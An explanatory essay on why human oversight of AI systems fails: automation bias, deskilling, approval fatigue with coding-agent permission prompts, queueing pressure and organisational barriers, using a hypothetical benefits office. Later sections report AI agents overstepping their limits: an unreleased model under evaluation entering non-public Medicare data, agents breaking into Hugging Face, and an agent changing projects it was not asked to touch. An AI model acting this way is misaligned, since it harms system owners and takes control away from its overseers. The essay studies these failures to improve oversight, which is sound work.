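For example, the prompt in the coding agent Codex, as described by Zhong and colleagues, lets users approve a type of command and never be asked about it again. Refusing does not stop the questions in the same way. Some agents run commands inside a protected area of the computer and, when the protection blocks one, ask whether to run it again without protection. A user who says no is left with an unfinished task and gets the same question at the next blocked command. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated requests push users to switch the protection off entirely.

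The 80 reports of automatic approval fit this pattern. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, which causes approval fatigue. They also conclude that uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but the reports can't establish it because they include no comparison with users who received fewer or clearer prompts.

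Even when approving and rejecting each take a single click, approving can be easier if the output is hard to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people given a language model's explanation relied more on AI answers that combined material from several sources. The paper suggests that they may have been avoiding effort. A reviewer in the benefits office who has to compare a lease, three payslips and a bank statement faces the same temptation. Showing the relevant lines side by side would make justified rejections easier without making unjustified ones more likely.

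The office could ask for the same short record, such as the document that settled the case, whether a reviewer confirms or rejects a flag. If it instead reversed the imbalance, so that confirming a flag required the ten-minute form and rejecting it took one click, reviewers could clear their queue by rejecting everything, and improper payments would continue. The office could then measure how long reviewers take to confirm a correct flag and to reject a wrong one, and redesign the screen if rejecting takes much longer for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

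## Why do reviewers miss errors they could have caught?

Suppose the benefits office fixes its review screen. Reviewers see the current claim file with the model's reasons marked on it, rejecting a flag takes no longer than confirming one, and four minutes is enough for every file. Reviewers will still confirm some wrong flags, even with the evidence against those flags in front of them.

One reason is automation bias. A reviewer who has seen the model get hundreds of claims right may follow its next flag and discount a payslip that contradicts it. Her attention may also decline during the day, and because only one flag in twenty is wrong, she may stop expecting to find an error. Over the years, she may become unable to assess a claim without the model. These failures all end with her clicking "confirm", but they need different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer but does nothing for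 one who has forgotten the rules on seasonal income.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers and psychologists encountered most of these problems long before modern AI. Langer and colleagues report that Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg told the Dagstuhl seminar that many of the "new" problems in human oversight are not new. In the best-known account of them, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with tasks it no longer prepares them to do.

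Her examples come mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong already. But an operator who has only been watching is out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments. One who has lost the skill makes the output swing above and below the target, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

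Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and build it only by acting and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants still had the skills they had learned by running them by hand, but later generations would not. The same could happen at the benefits office, where the longer-serving reviewers once assessed whole claims themselves. A reviewer hired after the model arrived has seen only flagged claims with the model's reasons attached, and if the legal unit doesn't share appeal results, she never learns which of her decisions were wrong.

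Watching is difficult even for a skilled person. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

That half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to the benefits office, where each reviewer makes a decision every four minutes. But each reviewer sees a wrong flag only about once every hour and a half, so she can be busy all morning and find very few errors, even if she reads carefully.

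Bainbridge argues that a person monitoring a computer may have "an impossible task". If an organisation installs the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. The argument is convincing when the person and the computer have the same information. It is weaker in the benefits office, where a reviewer can read a letter that arrived after the model's last update.

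She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She argued from examples and earlier research, and didn't measure how quickly skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

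### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a wrong flag because she can't tell it from a correct one, or because she has some doubts and confirms it anyway. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to oversight and argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, which in turn depends on sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is her tendency to report an error, given the evidence she perceives. The criterion measures this tendency as the amount of evidence she wants before she objects.

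"Errors" here include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Benefit rules determine whether a claimant was entitled to money, but reviewers need to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs they missed. If a model flagged tenants' claims twice as often as homeowners', one reviewer might call this unfair, while another might see no problem because tenants' claims contained twice as many mistakes.

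For the benefits office, imagine that every file gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious the flag is. Impressions of correct flags form a bell curve, and impressions of wrong flags form a second curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which the reviewer rejects the flag, measured from halfway between the centres. A neutral reviewer has c = 0, and one who wants more evidence before rejecting has a higher c. The two rates that matter are:

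- share of wrong flags caught: H = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of correct flags rejected by mistake: F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, H = Φ(1), or 84.1 per cent, and F = Φ(−1), or 15.9 per cent. The reviewers catch about 13.5 of the 16 wrong flags and reject about 48 of the 304 correct ones.

If pressure to clear the queue then moves the criterion one unit towards approval, H falls to Φ(0), or 50 per cent, and F to Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent. Each day the reviewers catch 8 wrong flags and mistakenly reject about 7 correct ones. The number of wrong flags they miss has more than tripled, from 2.5 to 8 a day, although they can tell correct flags from wrong ones just as well as before.

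| Reviewers | d′ | c | Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags missed | Correct flags rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 48 | 84% |
| Same ability, under pressure to approve | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 95% |
| Same ability, aiming for the highest accuracy | 2 | 1.47 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 96% |
| Half the sensitivity, neutral | 1 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 94 | 69% |
| Confirm every flag | – | – | 0 | 16 | 0 | 95% |

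Reviewers under pressure miss more errors, but their overall accuracy rises. An office that assessed its staff by accuracy would think the pressure had improved their work. It might even have applied the pressure because neutral reviewers reject about 62 flags a day, and nearly four in five of those rejections are mistakes.

The two faults leave different traces. When the criterion moves towards approval, both rates fall, so reviewers catch fewer errors and also reject fewer correct flags. When sensitivity falls and the criterion stays neutral, reviewers catch fewer errors and reject more correct flags. If the office knows the right answer for a sample of flags, for instance because it planted some errors itself, it can calculate both values:

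- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ. Real reviewers' judgements won't fit two equal bell curves exactly, and their criterion will vary from file to file, so the results are estimates. These estimates can still help prevent an expensive mistake, such as retraining people to recognise wrong flags when they already recognise them but let them pass.

The theory also partly explains why people tend to miss rare targets. When there are 19 correct flags for every wrong one, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible does best with a criterion of ln(19)/2, or about 1.47, at which she catches only 5 of the 16 wrong flags. If half the flags were wrong, her best criterion would be neutral, and she would catch 84 per cent of the wrong ones. She can therefore miss most of the rare errors while fully alert and without any prejudice in favour of the machine,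 because she has learned the odds. By contrast, a reviewer whose mind has drifted barely reads the file, so she has less evidence to judge by and her sensitivity falls.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers test how readily people accept a machine's errors by giving them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated them on the standard scale for breast imaging. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

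When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Loss of skill can't explain a change between one mammogram and the next, so the experiment is evidence of automation bias. However, it probably overstates the harm that the wrong suggestions did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, describes the figures near 80 per cent as accuracy under correct advice, so part of the fall may come from losing the help of correct suggestions.

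A smaller experiment avoids this problem because the same readers also judged the same images without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

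A false mark on a healthy vessel is much like a wrong flag on a valid claim, since in both cases the person has to say that the machine has reported a problem that doesn't exist. The aneurysm study is therefore the more relevant of the two for the benefits office, but its nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammography experiment suggests they aren't.

Telling people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being warned. A warning on the benefits screen would probably also have little effect.

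People also follow wrong AI answers outside medicine. They did so in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which used law school admission questions, and in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Neither experiment tested whether using AI had made anyone less skilled.

Reviewers who change their minds after seeing AI output may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiologists in training revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These were the trainees' own explanations,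 and people don't always know why they changed their minds. In the benefits office, a reviewer makes good use of the model's reason by reopening the file because of it, but learns nothing new about the claim by merely feeling surer.

In all of these experiments, a far larger share of the advice was wrong than in the benefits office. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the office's flags. The office's reviewers have better reason to trust the model and fewer chances to discover its faults, so they may miss a larger share of its errors. None of the experiments tested this directly.

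### Does working with AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

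The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4 per cent). This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

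The patients had changed too. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still lower, by 31 per cent. Other differences are harder to adjust for. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra workload might explain the decline (comment to the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found.

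Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. Doctors who become used to the marks may search less thoroughly on days without them, and could return to their old habits if they noticed. The detection rate counts only successes, so without a measure of false alarms, nobody can say whether sensitivity or the criterion changed. The Polish study therefore confounds skill loss with over-reliance, and both with changes in patients and workload.

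*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of lasting skill loss because the researchers took the software away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the two teams weren't wholly separate.

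| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, on AI-free days |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced group's higher final rate almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

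Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is removed. That would reconcile the two studies, but they would also be consistent if there was no real loss in Poland. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and the inexperienced doctors had been taking part for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. Three of them contributed 25 examinations or fewer to that phase.

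Neither study tests Bainbridge's main concern, which was about operators who had stopped doing the work themselves. The doctors still handled the instrument and inspected the bowel in every examination, while the software only marked places to look. A reviewer who never assesses a claim from scratch is more like Bainbridge's operators than like the doctors. Results covering a few months or two years also can't show how a career of confirming flags would affect that reviewer.

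Skill loss would also make automation bias worse. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, inexperienced readers followed wrong advice most. If new reviewers rely on the model before they learn to assess claims, the office may never replace the experienced reviewers who are best able to resist the model's errors.

### When following the machine makes sense

Following a system that is usually right can be rational, even though it will sometimes lead to mistakes. An experiment that counts only the harm from wrong advice misses the benefit of correct advice. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A trial of similar software at her own hospital found no significant difference.

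People can also follow a machine too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), which concerns automated aids that give alarms, warnings or diagnoses, cites earlier research suggesting that people move their criterion toward the aid's advice, but by less than would be best. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

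Judging by the mammography figures, the same people can reject a machine's correct suggestions and accept its wrong ones. The inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. If those rates held across the last 40 mammograms, they rated about 62 per cent correctly overall. Copying every suggestion would have given 70 per cent, and the very experienced readers managed about 71 per cent. The inexperienced readers' problem was less how much they trusted the suggestions than which ones they trusted, and telling them to be more sceptical would have led them to reject more of the correct ones.

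In the benefits office, the right amount of deference depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the reviewers moved from the approving criterion back to the neutral one, they would save another 5.5 households a day from losing their payments, but about 41 more improper payments would continue. The neutral criterion is better only if wrongly stopping one payment is at least seven and a half times as bad as letting an improper one continue. The agency should make that judgement openly, because otherwise each reviewer will make it alone, probably without realising it.

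A reviewer who follows the model every time adds nothing to it. Reviewers and a machine can do better together than either does alone when they make different mistakes and the reviewer can tell which of them is more likely to be right in a given case. Signal detection theory gives the best possible result for two sources of evidence whose errors are independent:

- combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose the office adds a tool that compares each flag with documents that arrived overnight, with a d′ of 1.5 on its own. The reviewers have a d′ of 2, so the combined d′ is 2.5 if they give the tool exactly the right weight, which people often fail to do. At that value and a neutral criterion, the reviewers would catch about 14.3 wrong flags instead of 13.5 and mistakenly reject 32 correct ones instead of 48.

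The way a system presents its advice can also affect whether reviewers catch errors. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that, for certain tasks, people decide more accurately when they may choose only from options the system proposes. This restriction helps if the options nearly always include the right answer, but when they don't, a reviewer who knows the right answer cannot choose it.

Reviewers can also improve on average while still missing errors in the cases for which an organisation needs them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on difficult cases. If the benefits office's new tool used the same outdated database as the model, it would support the model's wrong flag on a claimant whose proof had arrived that morning, giving the reviewer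 a second reason to confirm it.

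## What happens when cases arrive too fast or warnings too late?

A reviewer who can recognise a wrong flag still needs time to check each one. The three reviewers at the benefits office have had just enough time so far. They spend four minutes on each flag, so together they can handle 45 an hour, and the model sends them 40. A busy week could push the number of flags above 45 an hour and leave the reviewers too little time for effective oversight.

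### The benefits office as a queue

Suppose the model starts sending 60 flags an hour. If the reviewers keep spending four minutes on each, they finish 45 and the backlog grows by 15 an hour. To keep up, they would have to cut their time to three minutes per flag.

| Flags arriving per hour | Backlog after eight hours at four minutes per flag | Time per flag if reviewers clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
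| 40 | 0 | 4.5 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 120 | 3 minutes |
| 90 | 360 | 2 minutes |

A backlog lasts much longer than the surge that caused it. When arrivals return to 40 an hour, the reviewers can handle only five extra flags an hour, so clearing the 120 left from one bad day takes 24 working hours, or three full days without a break. Sick leave has a similar effect. Two reviewers can handle 30 flags an hour, so an ordinary day with one person absent ends with 80 flags unanswered. If the office treats unanswered flags as confirmed at closing time, those payments stop. About four of the 80 would belong to entitled households whose files nobody had opened.

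Delays also build up before the office reaches its limit, because flags arrive unevenly and some files take longer than others. A standard queueing model, in which arrivals and review times both vary at random, gives an average wait of nearly ten minutes at 40 flags an hour. At 44 an hour, still below capacity, the average wait would eventually approach an hour.

A long queue is easy to notice because managers can count the unanswered flags every evening and claimants telephone to ask what has happened. When reviewers speed up instead, they clear the queue by closing time, and the office looks productive because it has made 480 decisions rather than 320. But the extra mistakes are among the confirmed flags, which nobody checks again unless a claimant appeals.

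Those mistakes could increase faster than the workload. If 5 per cent of the 480 flags are wrong, the reviewers now face 24 wrong flags a day instead of 16. Suppose they used to catch three-quarters of them but now, with a minute less for each file, catch half. The number they miss rises from 4 to 12 a day, although the workload has grown by only half. The office would notice the change only if it recorded how long each review takes, and an average could still mislead. A three-minute average could mean three minutes for every file, or five minutes for half of them and one minute for the rest.

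A new deployment and a deliberate flood of claims both cut the time reviewers have for each file, but an attacker can also choose the moment. When one of the three reviewers is absent, 60 flags an hour leave the other two with two minutes per flag. If the attacker's claims are all fraudulent, the extra flags are all correct, and the share of wrong flags falls from 5 to about 3 per cent, which gives the reviewers even less reason to expect an error. With a new deployment, the flags may be wrong in ways the reviewers have never seen.

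### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents face a similar queue, but with less slack. A coding agent's user is the only reviewer of its permission requests, and work often stops until she answers. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when a person has to answer many such requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default.

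Repetition made many respondents less careful, and a third said that their scrutiny had declined over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. At that rate, a user who took five seconds to answer each request would spend half their time answering them.

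Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of software, said they read none of what the agent wrote, checked that the result worked and released it. That check may show that the program runs, but not which other files the agent read or changed. In the survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

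Scrutiny declined more for some requests than for others. About three-quarters of respondents looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the prompt makes the danger visible, but an uninformative prompt gives the user no reason to slow down.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is weak evidence of what a user wants. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may trust the action, or may be tired or running late, and the log records the same click either way. This matters because some proposed permission systems use past decisions to predict future ones. Suppose the benefits office installed software that learned from its reviewers' confirmations. If the reviewers hurried through a type of flag on Friday afternoon, the software might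 confirm similar flags on Monday without anyone examining them.

An agent can do more than a user approved, even when the user considered the approval carefully. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and the agent also made changes to other projects that the interviewee had not asked for.

The survey is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. In the survey, 70.1 per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful.

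### How often users refuse

Usage records don't rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would confirm 95 per cent of the flags, and most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which does not require her to judge whether a command is dangerous.

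Many users have stopped answering some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

An experiment gives stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

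The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. Without a count of the harmless commands that testers refused, nobody can tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped looking. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts in its product with an automated check. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at several times the testers' rate, they would still approve most of them.

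The experiment can't show how quickly a reviewer in the benefits office would tire. She reaches her fiftieth flag after three hours and twenty minutes, whereas someone answering a coding agent's prompts might reach the fiftieth within minutes. She also reads a whole file for each flag, which may keep her more alert or exhaust her sooner.

Some experienced users who switch off prompts seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 per cent. Supervising this way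 saves a great deal of clicking, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it works best for changes that the user can undo.

### The cost of review

An organisation could respond to a growing queue by hiring more reviewers. A fourth reviewer would let the benefits office check 60 flags an hour, exactly enough to keep spending four minutes on each. The existing three reviewers could also check 60 an hour, without the expense of another salary, if they cut the time to three minutes per flag.

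McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable costs of running an AI customer-service agent in a bank. This is a general estimate based on the consultancy's own analysis, though the opinion article in The Business Times that cited it presented it as a finding about one agent. It leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure. Tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for a model's use, make up another 20 to 25 per cent. Human oversight costs so much partly because specialists in risk and in the bank's various functions often carry it out.

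If these estimates are right, cutting review time would save the most. Out of every $100 in variable costs, about $72 pays for oversight and $23 for tokens. Halving the price of tokens would save less than $12, while halving the time spent on review would save about $36. McKinsey advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need special handling and to simplify expensive reviews. A better-organised file can save time without hiding errors. But a manager who just told reviewers to work twice as fast would report the same saving, and the cost of the errors they missed would fall on customers or appear in another department's accounts.

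McKinsey favours high volumes because they spread an agent's fixed costs over more cases, but the cost of reviewing each case doesn't fall in the same way. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. With one run per customer, growth from 2,500 to 5,000 new customers a year would double the number of reviews, from between 250 and 500 to between 500 and 1,000. The bank then has to pay for the additional review hours or give reviewers less time for each case.

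If approval fatigue leads reviewers to reject almost nothing, a manager looking for savings may conclude that there is almost nothing to reject and that the checkpoint is a waste of money. Wei You Pan accepts in The Business Times that some checkpoints may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. To decide whether a checkpoint prevents harm, however, an organisation needs to know how many errors passed through it, which it can't learn from a count of rejections.

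### Warnings that nobody acts on in time

A correct warning can fail if it reaches the right person too late. Suppose a claimant calls the benefits office on Monday because her payment has stopped, although she sent in proof of her income. The telephone staff write "payment query" in an inbox that the reviewers and the legal unit share, and each group assumes the other will answer. On Thursday, the day after her rent was due, a reviewer opens the message, finds no mention of the document and asks her to send it again.

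In this example, the office reviewed the case only after the payment had stopped, nobody was responsible for the alert, and the one fact that would have settled the matter was lost in the handover. Nobody made a difficult decision badly. The people involved may have spent ten minutes on the case in total. Almost all of the delay was waiting time, so faster reviewers would have made little difference.

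Dan Leiva, an adviser to companies on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that an organisation has to name a specific person who is responsible for a decision and has the authority to stop the process. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it addresses a pattern in Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis, in which several controllers each assume that someone else will act. The named person also needs a deputy to handle alerts when they are on holiday.

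### The Medicare incident in Australia

In 2026, an AI agent breached an Australian government website, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it three months later. During an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public data on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the model gained access on 18 June, OpenAI discovered the breach in August, and it notified the government on 10 September. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

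Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened inside Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to a record of it at OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
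| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From first reading to confirmation by the agency | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From confirmation to notice to the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

The first two periods are approximate because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and may have found it earlier. Together they account for about 83 of the 92 days. During that time, Services Australia had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because it could take the website offline, but it lacked epistemic access, because it didn't know that it had a reason to. Its staff took the site down on the day they confirmed the problem.

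OpenAI discovered the access by reviewing old records of its agents' activity. It began the review after it was revealed that some of the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US technology company. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, too many for people to read. At four minutes each, one billion runs would take about 67 million hours. OpenAI uses AI models to help with the search, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A review on this scale can find incidents that would otherwise stay hidden, but only after they have had their effects.

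OpenAI then waited about four weeks to share its finding. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it should have informed them much sooner, even with partial information. Early notice would have let Services Australia examine its own logs while OpenAI examined the model's. It would also have let the agency decide whether to keep the website running in the meantime, which only the agency could do. OpenAI's original reasoning is still understandable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and may embarrass the sender.

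The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address where members of the public could report security problems. Nobody noticed it until the security team's daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. Services Australia had a security centre that was staffed around the clock, but urgent warnings sent to that address waited for the same routine check as ordinary tips.

After confirming the vulnerability on 15 September, the agency escalated the incident but rated its impact "low". Three days later, a written briefing for the responsible minister repeated the rating and said the breach had no regulatory implications. "Low" was defensible as a technical rating because there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been exposed. But it left out what would matter most to the government, that a company's AI agent had entered a public system without being told to. Information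 Age calls the incident the first of its kind in Australia. Anyone who read only the rating would have had little reason to hurry, though the documents don't prove that it slowed anyone down, and the minister asked for an urgent meeting before she received the written briefing.

The country's AI Safety Institute was also left out at first. On 19 September, someone from the minister's office asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved the institute. He said he hadn't, because his team had focused on verifying and containing the breach, and he offered to contact the institute the following week. The institute and the Prime Minister's office both heard about the incident that same day. Zimmermann reported on 23 September that the Prime Minister had made the incident public (*OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*, 2026).

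At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. The affected agency therefore depended on the company responsible for the agent to tell it about the breach. OpenAI assured the inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately, sends them regular updates, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A legal deadline could shorten the four weeks that OpenAI held its finding, but not the weeks before it noticed the incident. The deadline would also help less if the report still went to an inbox that staff check once a day.

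## How do roles, targets and authority keep reviewers from acting?

A reviewer can have a clear screen, enough time and a prompt warning, and still let an error through because of how her organisation set up the job. She may need permission she can't get, or know that an objection will count against her. The table lists five organisational failures and the condition for effective oversight that each one removes.

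| Failure | In the benefits office | Condition it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No authority to stop the system | Reviewers see that the model has started to flag everyone who moves house, but only the head of the office may pause it | Causal power |
| Targets that punish disagreement | A reviewer who rejects more than a set share of flags gets a poor appraisal | Fitting intentions, and self-control if the penalty is severe |
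| Divided duties | One team answers for the model, another for single flags and a third for appeals, and nobody decides whether to keep using the model | Epistemic access or causal power, because no one person has both |
| Conflict of interest | The reviewers' own department keeps the money it saves by stopping payments | Fitting intentions |
| Bribery or coercion | Somebody pays or threatens a reviewer to decide a case a certain way | Fitting intentions (bribery) or self-control (coercion) |

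The office's reviewers have the authority to reject a single flag but not to pause the model. Suppose an update causes the model to wrongly flag another 40 entitled people a day because they have moved house, and the reviewers catch half of these errors. Then 20 more households lose their payments each day that the reviewers wait for the head of the office to answer their request for a pause. The AI Act's duty to give reviewers the necessary authority would achieve little here if the office applied it only to single flags.

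Divided duties are harder to spot, because the organisation as a whole may seem to meet all four conditions. The legal unit knows from appeals that the model is getting worse, the IT department can switch it off, and the reviewers want the errors to stop. But Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe a single reviewer, and nobody in this office meets all of them. The same person has to hear about the appeals and have the right to order that the model be switched off.

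Conflicts of interest and bribery both change what a reviewer wants, but a conflict of interest can affect an honest person. A reviewer whose department keeps the savings may sincerely believe she is protecting public money when she confirms a doubtful flag. A yearly bonus for rejecting few flags could influence her as much as a bribe of the same size from an outsider. The bonus is also legal, and the office would offer it to all three reviewers.

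### An ordinary instruction with an attacker's effect

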